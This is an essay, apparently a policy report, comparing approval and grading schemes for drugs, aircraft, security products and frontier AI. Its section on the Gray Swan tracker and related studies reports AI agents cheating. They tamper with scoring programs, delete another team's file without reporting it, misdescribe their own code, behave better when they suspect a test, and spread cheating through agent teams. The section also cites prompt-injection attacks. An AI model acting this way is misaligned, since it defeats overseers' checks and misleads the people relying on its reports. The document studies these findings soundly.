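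Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that drug approvals bunched just before the review deadline. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed show no such peak.

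Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline may have been less safe. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported this in 2008, and Carpenter corrected the figures after the FDA found errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed cases could change the result. Using a larger sample, Carpenter and colleagues estimated in 2012 that approval just before a deadline roughly tripled the odds of a severe new warning and raised the odds of a safety withdrawal almost sevenfold.

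Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli reject these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out other obvious influences on safety. When they corrected both problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by studying informal deadlines. In a sample covering the US, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, although no regulator they knew of had a formal year-end quota. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Drugs approved during these surges had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths than other drugs. They did not seem to be more complicated, and companies had not timed their applications for a December decision. Cohen and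 colleagues think regulators were hurrying to finish pending work before the holidays, and that they favoured approval because people notice an approval immediately but may not discover side effects for years.

Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs generate more of them. But the pattern holds in several countries with different rules, which makes it stronger evidence than the American deadline result alone. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the lives saved by getting drugs to patients sooner. An AI regulator with a legal time limit for each review would face similar pressure, and a developer that releases a new model every few months would add to it.

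### Trial results close to the pass mark

Drug companies also face a cut-off, because regulators usually want a trial's main result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This means that an ineffective drug would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If companies were adjusting the results of failed trials to meet the cut-off, results should bunch just past it, as they do in academic journals in several fields.

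Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, looked for this bunching among thousands of results in the official American trial registry and found none. They did find a jump at the threshold in phase III trials by smaller companies, but the number of results stayed high well beyond it, which suggests that these companies left some failures unreported rather than inflating near misses.

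Company-sponsored trials also produced significant results more often in phase III (71%) than in phase II (about 46%). For universities and other non-commercial sponsors, the figure was 35% in both. The companies' increase could be innocent, since they drop drugs that do badly in phase II. Adda and colleagues matched the trials to see which drugs had continued, and found that this selection accounted for almost all of the increase at the ten largest companies, but only part of it at smaller ones.

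This difference fits Carpenter and Ezell's argument that companies with more drugs to submit have more reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. A small company may depend on a single drug and have little reputation to lose. Still, the FDA's pass mark seems to have led to less manipulation overall than San Diego's 90-point cutoff for an A. A company has to name its main measure of success before the trial begins, and it cannot adjust a drug's effect on patients as precisely as a refrigerator maker can adjust electricity use.

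### Grades inside a yes-or-no system

During the HIV epidemic, patients had to wait for promising treatments while companies completed the trials the law required. The FDA responded in 1992 with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a longer or better life. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. In effect, the FDA now has three ordered outcomes: rejection, provisional approval and full approval. It can also restrict a drug to certain patients, as it has done with Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy.

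By the end of 2024 the FDA had granted 344 accelerated approvals, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*. Of these, 189 had become full approvals and 45 had ended in withdrawal. The other 110 were unresolved, though 87 of those were less than five years old.

Provisional approval reverses a company's incentive to hurry, because the company loses sales while it lacks the evidence for approval, but once approved it can protect sales by running its trial slowly. A 2022 report by government inspectors found 104 drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* reports that 35 of them had missed a planned completion date, four by between five and 12 years. More recently, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs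 awaiting confirmation in the US were overdue, compared with four of 78 in China. Lateness is also a bad sign about the drug itself, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest.

Congress tightened the rules at the end of 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before it gets provisional approval. Congress also made withdrawal faster. The FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after its maker objected. Another contested withdrawal took seven months under the new rules. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

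Regulators can also use the lower tier to approve drugs that fall short of the higher one. In November 2020 an advisory committee voted against full approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. In June 2021 the FDA gave it accelerated approval instead, because it removed a protein from patients' brains, although trials had already tested its effect on symptoms and found weak results. Three committee members resigned. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, a muscular dystrophy drug that raised a missing protein to less than 1% of its normal level, although FDA staff had thought it would need to reach at least 10%. Its maker still sells it without having confirmed that it helps patients.

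Many insurers restrict payment for drugs that have only provisional approval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said it would pay for Aduhelm and similar drugs only if more evidence was collected. Full approval can also mean less than patients might expect. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that got provisional approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed the growth of tumours. A third of those that later got full approval had not been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives.

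A provisional licence for an AI model could have the same problem sooner. A confirmatory drug trial often takes three or four years, and a developer would replace its model several times in that period.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft by issuing a type certificate. Early in the project, the FAA and the manufacturer agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will prove that the design meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory tests or flight tests. Between 2010 and 2024, accidents on scheduled US airliners killed only two passengers, though much of this safety is due to pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control.

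The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than an outsider would, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry because it was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus. It updated the 737, a 1960s design, and the update needed less new approval than a new aircraft would have. The MAX's larger engines changed the way it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

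An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without important FAA officials knowing. Boeing had also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which helped the company keep a promise to airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about that test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered had perceived potential "undue pressure" in their work.

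The committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight." It was also struck that Boeing and the FAA both believed the MAX complied with the rules, so better enforcement of the same pass mark might not have prevented its approval. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA let the plane keep flying until three days after the second crash, by which time many other countries had grounded it.

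A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve each of their employees who acts on its behalf. Managers who pressure those employees face fines. These changes cover how designs are approved, but a factory can still depart from an approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing certify finished MAX aircraft as fit to fly, and it restored part of that power only in September 2025.

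An AI regulator would probably have to delegate as well, since many of the people who understand a new model best work for its developer.

### Where the approval model fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They first point out that a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer or customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. It is hard to say when such changes result in a new product. Supporters of approval can reasonably reply that aircraft change too, and that manufacturers need fresh approval for significant changes. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a dangerous change can look minor on paper.

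The regulator also needs to see the tests. Drug trials take place in hospitals and clinics, often with outside scientists and statisticians, so a company would struggle to hide one. AI developers do much of their testing privately and may not record all of it. Banks are secretive too, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. No comparable workforce exists for AI. The power to withhold approval partly addresses this problem, because a regulator can reject any model whose developer withholds its records.

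Another condition is that companies cannot easily avoid the system. Insurers do not usually pay for unapproved drugs, and a failed drug left on the shelf is unlikely to hurt anybody. But a thief could steal an unreleased AI model, or its developer could use it internally. Approval before release, which the MONITOR Act would require, comes too late to prevent either. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Supporters of approval can point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators should notice it. As for weaker rules abroad, European drug regulation used to be laxer than American regulation but moved towards the stricter standard.

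One published scheme adapts the FAA's type certification to address some of these problems. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to submit a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and a plan for securing it. During training, which the regulator would monitor, the two sides would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify how the developer could release it and which safeguards had to stay in place. The proposal includes two caveats. A company might still secretly use an uncertified model internally, and current tests are not reliable enough to show that a model meets the requirements.

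That last admission concerns perhaps the greatest obstacle, in Carpenter and Ezell's view. Drug regulators know which harms to look for. Liver damage, for example, is common enough in large trials for statisticians to estimate its probability. The worst harms from AI have never happened, and testers can only look for dangers that somebody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a US regulator's stress tests of the mortgage-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

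One possible reply is that the FAA certifies aircraft without waiting for crash statistics. It requires engineers to show, part by part, that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. But this depends on knowing how the parts work. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS themselves and still misjudged how pilots would respond to it, and nobody understands the inner workings of a large AI model nearly as well as they understood MCAS. For now, the objection seems stronger to me.

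Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with little more than the power to inspect medicines and remove them after they went on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulators might likewise begin with reporting rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

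### Reasons to go beyond the pass mark

Approval gives a company no direct reward for being safer than the regulator requires, but lawsuits, recalls and competition might.

Approval protects companies from lawsuits under some laws but not others. In 2009 the US Supreme Court let a patient sue the maker of an FDA-approved drug over inadequate warnings. A year earlier, it had blocked most such claims over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Drug makers therefore have a stronger legal reason than makers of those devices to improve their warnings after approval. An AI law that treated approval as a defence in court would weaken developers' incentive to do more than approval requires.

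A recall can cost a company far more than a lawsuit. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion, while the company settled the criminal case for $2.5 billion. But the threat of such a loss did not prevent the mistakes, perhaps because nobody in charge expected them to come to light. The threat is weaker still when a company can keep selling a product for years while it contests a withdrawal, as Makena's maker did.

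Competition rewards companies only for qualities their customers can see. Airlines could easily compare the MAX's fuel consumption and training costs with those of its Airbus rival, but they could not see that its safety depended on a single sensor. Boeing therefore had a competitive reason to save money on pilot training but not to add a second sensor. If the FAA had published a grade for how far each aircraft exceeded the legal minimum, airlines might have asked for a wider margin, but the FAA would have based that grade on the same faulty analysis it used to approve the MAX.

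## Safety grades already given to AI companies and models

The safety grades given to AI companies and their models so far come from nonprofits, an industry consortium and a security start-up. None of these graders can keep a model off the market. Some judge how a company behaves or what it promises in writing, and others test its models.

### A report card for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since November 2024. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers and whether it pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. ("Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.)

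Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts, six of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

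| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score needed for the next letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 2.3 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | 0.7 |

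These letters depend heavily on a rounding rule. The index's table rounds each score down to a letter grade, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, but the accompanying text lists the same score as a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would get higher grades. Anthropic would have a B−, and only Mistral would fail.

OpenAI is also close enough to a C+ that one reviewer could change its grade. If one of four reviewers in a domain graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would rise by 1/24, or about 0.04, which is twice what it needs.

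### Comparing one edition with the next

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, four companies fell by a full letter or less, Meta improved, and three stayed the same. The two editions are fairly comparable because the institute kept 35 indicators from December and added only two, on major safety incidents and military use. Six of the seven reviewers had also served before.

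Even so, small grade changes between editions mean little. Both new indicators belong to the current harms domain and give reviewers more bad news to consider, so they may have lowered some grades without any company behaving worse. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the new reviewer was stricter than the others. Reviewers may also have changed how much weight they gave to the same evidence. OpenAI's July grade is a C in the table but a C+ in the text, so it is unclear whether its grade fell at all.

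The drops for xAI and DeepSeek are larger, but xAI's may be partly because it did not answer the survey for the first time, and answering is one of the 37 indicators. Comparisons with the first edition are even less reliable because it covered only six companies.

There is no sign of grade inflation so far. No company got more than a C+ in either of the last two editions, whereas nearly every San Diego restaurant has an A.

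### Grading what companies disclose

The index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it cannot verify their claims and finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that reveals little about them. For example, it does not grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that the index and a similar report left out some of its safety work.

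Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Four companies with no published safety framework got some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". A company can therefore gain a little credit by signing such commitments, even if it doesn't change its practices.

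The overall average has the same drawback as the hospital stars. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, which covers the most serious harms. One reviewer also complained of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than their rivals' although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A ranking can encourage this, because a company can advertise that it came first even if all nine companies performed poorly.

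### Scoring the promises themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It examined only written commitments. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management.

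Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Under many frameworks, the company only "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. A regulator could use this figure to set a demanding but feasible standard. Every framework in the study would fail at a pass mark of 50%, but each company could reach it by adopting its competitors' best commitments. The largest gap is in governance, where the best available commitments would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can improve there without a scientific breakthrough, for instance by appointing an executive responsible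 for risk.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not apply them to any company. Stelling and colleagues argue that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify what a company must do to satisfy them. They therefore give a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

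With that much detail, outsiders can check the scores, but companies can also see which sentences to add to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company may not do what it has written. A company could therefore raise its score considerably with a few days of drafting.

A California law, SB 53, may discourage companies from making precise safety promises. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise promise earns a better score from Stelling and colleagues but is easier to break than a vague one. If the fines turn out to be a serious threat, companies may prefer the worse score.

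### Grades relative to other models

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for benchmarks of computer hardware, grades models directly. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and suicide, and counts the answers that break its safety rules. Four of the five grades depend on how this count compares with a reference system's. MLCommons based the reference system on small models that performed well on safety and whose weights anyone can download. The last column of the table assumes that the reference system gives unsafe answers 2% of the time.

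| Grade | Unsafe answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of all answers | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

A relative scale is easy to keep up to date. If models in general get safer, MLCommons can choose a better reference system, and all the cut-offs except the top one tighten at once. EU officials need years to tighten the grades for washing machines. The drawback is that "Good" means about as safe as a decent small model, whose answers to dangerous questions may contain little useful information. The same level of safety may not be enough for a more capable model.

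Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that models' AILuminate grades fell when testers used adversarial prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. A grade based on ordinary prompts is still useful to a company whose customers ask ordinary questions, but it is a poor guide to what a determined criminal could get from the same model.

### A pass mark for cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, publishes failure rates without turning them into grades, so readers can compare the effects of different cut-offs on the same results. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) cheat on ordinary work.

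*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

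The table shows seven of the 20 models tested. Its 5% pass mark and grading scale are both hypothetical. Rates below 2% get an A, rates up to 5% a B, rates up to 25% a C, and higher rates a D.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Pass mark at 5% | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Pass | A |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Pass | B |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Pass | B |
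| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Fail | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | Fail | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Fail | D |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Fail | D |

A customer who saw only the passes and fails could not tell that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, or that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The tiers would show both differences, but not the one between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

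Tiered grades and a pass mark would also reward different improvements. If a developer cut a model's cheating rate from 62.8% to 8%, the model would still fail, but its grade would rise from a D to a C. If Anthropic cut Fable's rate from 4.1% to 0.8%, it would gain nothing under the pass mark, but Fable's grade would rise from a B to an A. If failing meant a ban, however, Google would be under far more pressure to cut Gemini 4 Neon's rate by the three points it needs to pass than if the model only received a C. A ban would also take Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash off the market, while a D would let them stay.

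Results under both schemes are less certain than they look. Faisal reports a margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be on either side of the pass mark, and it could deserve an A, a B or a C on the tiered scale. Each additional cut-off adds another point at which chance can decide a model's grade. Gray Swan could narrow the margin by running more tests, but this would cost more.

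An average over scenarios can also hide a serious flaw. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4% and pass, even if it cheated by disabling the software that monitors it.

### Why one rate is not a measure of safety

The models rank differently in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to read. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. A single grade for Google would be hard to interpret, because the company made both the model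 that cheated most and the two that best resisted prompt injection.

Even a pass mark on a single benchmark needs a stated number of attempts, because a limit that is strict for one attempt can be lax for many. Gray Swan also measures how often an attacker gets help with biological weapons in one try, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 6.2%. If a regulator allowed 5% per try and each try were independent, an attacker who made 15 tries against a model at that limit would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

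Other tests of cheating give different answers. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that on a benchmark still in development, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Gray Swan has them tied at 4.1%. With a pass mark of 5%, both models would pass one test and fail the other. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative, but it also shows how a grader can be misled. Some runs marked as cheating at first looked like the grading program's mistakes, because Fable's account of its work seemed honest. On closer inspection, Fable had misdescribed what its own code did. (Its cheating in one scenario also fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions mentioned that the test measured behaviour.)

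Governments also have difficulty counting cases of cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI warns that the model may miss some cases, so the report's figures are minimums. AISI also defines cheating as going outside the test's permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid, which is narrower than Gray Swan's definition.

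An agent's teammates may affect its behaviour as much as the company that made it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted (94%). When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate for a model working alone could therefore badly mislead a company that plans to deploy it in teams.

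These cheating rates may still matter, because a model that cheats on low-stakes tasks "points to larger problems", as the headline of Cawley (2026) puts it. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this connection: according to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to distrust a model, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the model may behave differently among other agents, under attack or when it does not suspect a test.

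### Whether companies have responded

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch he hoped the tracker would start a "race to the top" in safety. It is much too early to tell whether it will. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This makes it more like a credit-rating agency than the insurers' institute that crash-tests cars, although developers do not pay for their public results.

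The AI Safety Index has had more time to influence companies. The Future of Life Institute lists changes that would raise each company's score "with relatively modest effort", and some companies have improved. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth after it published a more detailed safety framework, among other changes. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, so the law is at least as likely as the grades to have prompted the improvements. The institute does not attribute any of them to its index.

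The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. These four companies had the highest grades, so being graded did not stop them from retreating on one of the commitments reviewers cared about most. The grades alone cannot show whether they would have retreated further without the index.

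Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Frontier developers compete fiercely for researchers, so there is reason to expect grades to have some effect on them. However, neither the Stelling study nor the index shows that any AI company changed its practices because of a grade.

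An analyst could test whether the index changes what companies do by comparing the practices it grades with similar ones it leaves out, before and after each edition. This is like comparing the two sides of the SUVs that were stronger on the side IIHS tested. If companies published more whistleblower policies but did no more to protect their models from theft, the index would be a plausible cause. The same pattern would also mean that companies were improving mainly where outsiders could see.

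## Levels of audit: grading how thoroughly a system was checked

The AI Safety Index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look inside the companies and to state in every report how thoroughly they looked, using one of the four AI Assurance Levels.

### Four levels of access

The table paraphrases their descriptions. They call the costs loose estimates.

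| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Several systems and some of their inner workings, samples of training records, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
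| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | The company has done no secret training above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, including chips and surprise visits to buildings | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities. At level 2, they also check that the model they received is the one customers use, and they ask staff how decisions are really made. These checks should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, though a company could still hide a second model. At level 3, auditors can look into anything that worries them. Level 4 is for readers of the audit who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with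 a safety agreement.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor who assesses a flagship model correctly can still misjudge its developer if, for example, one customer has a copy with weaker safeguards, or the company connects the model to a new tool a week after the test.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 feasible. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

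### Why the scale measures confidence

Brundage and colleagues borrow an idea from accountants, who tell readers whether a review gives "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Readers need to know how long the testing lasted and how much access the auditors had, because "we found nothing" means much more after three years with full access than after three weeks of testing.

Grading the audit is also easier than grading the system. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for judging a frontier developer's safety. Auditors don't need such criteria to report how long they spent and which records they saw. But the judgement about safety then appears only in the written conclusions, which many buyers will not read.

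Buyers could easily mistake the audit level for a safety grade. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the report appears, so most published findings will probably be favourable. Fixing those problems is good for safety, but people who usually see high levels beside favourable findings may start to treat a high level as a favourable finding in itself.

### Seven levels for computer security

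The Common Criteria apply a similar seven-level scale to computer security products. The maker of a firewall, for example, writes a security target, a document that lists what the product is supposed to do and which parts of it the evaluation covers. The maker then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against the document, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work.

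A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) points out that the features customers use most may lie outside the part that was examined. Patel, a former product evaluator at an American laboratory, also describes makers who leave a security function such as password checking to another system, so the evaluation assumes that the function works instead of testing it. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of a version of Windows that earned level 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

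Evaluations were slow and expensive. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000, and higher levels took longer and cost more. According to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), makers needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. Ten of the 18 US agencies that had bought certified products complained that the versions on the approved list were not the latest.

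Much of this effort went into paperwork. One laboratory told GAO that it had found flaws in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. To reach the highest levels, a maker must prove mathematically that its specification is sound, but not that the finished software follows it. Certified products have also had embarrassing weaknesses. Patel mentions a device for entering card PINs that an attacker could defeat with a small hole in the case and a paperclip. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, one of the scheme's main critics, who thought the scheme was sound but "not cost-effective".

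The evaluations did improve products. US officials told GAO that nearly every product had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. In a news report reproduced in Shostack's *Common Criteria*, the director of the US programme said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products, and that every product evaluated by then had been approved. The approval rate is less surprising given that makers wrote their own security targets and, as GAO notes, could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

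### Higher levels and known flaws

GAO complained in 2006 that the US programme had never measured its effectiveness. Janovsky and colleagues later came closer to a test by matching more than 5,000 certificates from around the world with a public database of security flaws. They checked whether products certified at higher levels had fewer or milder flaws while their certificates were valid.

Products with higher levels had about as many flaws as those with lower levels (a correlation of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero), but their flaws tended to be less severe (−0.28). The correlations were slightly stronger for one component of the level, which measures how hard evaluators looked for ways to attack the product (−0.08 with the number of flaws and −0.34 with their severity).

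These correlations do not prove that deeper checking made products safer, since products audited at high levels may differ in other ways. The database also includes only flaws that people have found and reported. Janovsky and colleagues left out smartcards because the smartcard industry rarely uses the database.

The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It builds on the Common Criteria but has only two levels, "substantial" and "high". A product's level depends on how thoroughly evaluators looked for ways to attack it. The correlations are some evidence for that choice, since this kind of checking seems to be more informative than the overall level.

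### Why the US dropped the levels

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, has replaced the levels with a fixed set of requirements for each type of product. A firewall either meets the requirements for firewalls or gets no certificate. Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* attributes the change partly to how much evaluations at higher levels cost and how long they took. NIAP hoped that more makers would apply if evaluations were quick and cheap.

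The testing laboratory atsec was sceptical. Its *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013) argued that lower costs come from less work, which means less scrutiny and less assurance. Laboratories earn more from longer evaluations, but the objection is reasonable. Fixed requirements may also be easier to prepare for.

The change gave makers a stronger incentive to improve the product itself. Previously, a maker whose device lacked a security feature could often leave that feature out of its security target. Patel gives the example of a requirement that a device store its own security logs. If the device has nowhere to store them, the maker now has to add storage, renegotiate its claims or abandon the evaluation. Because US national security agencies need certified products, the new system works much like binary approval for that part of the market.

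Frontier AI would be harder to certify this way, because regulators would first have to agree on the requirements, and the model would have to stay the same long enough for an auditor to check it. Patel notes that the Common Criteria are already hard to apply to cloud software that changes continually. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when a developer makes a significant change.

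### One model, two audits

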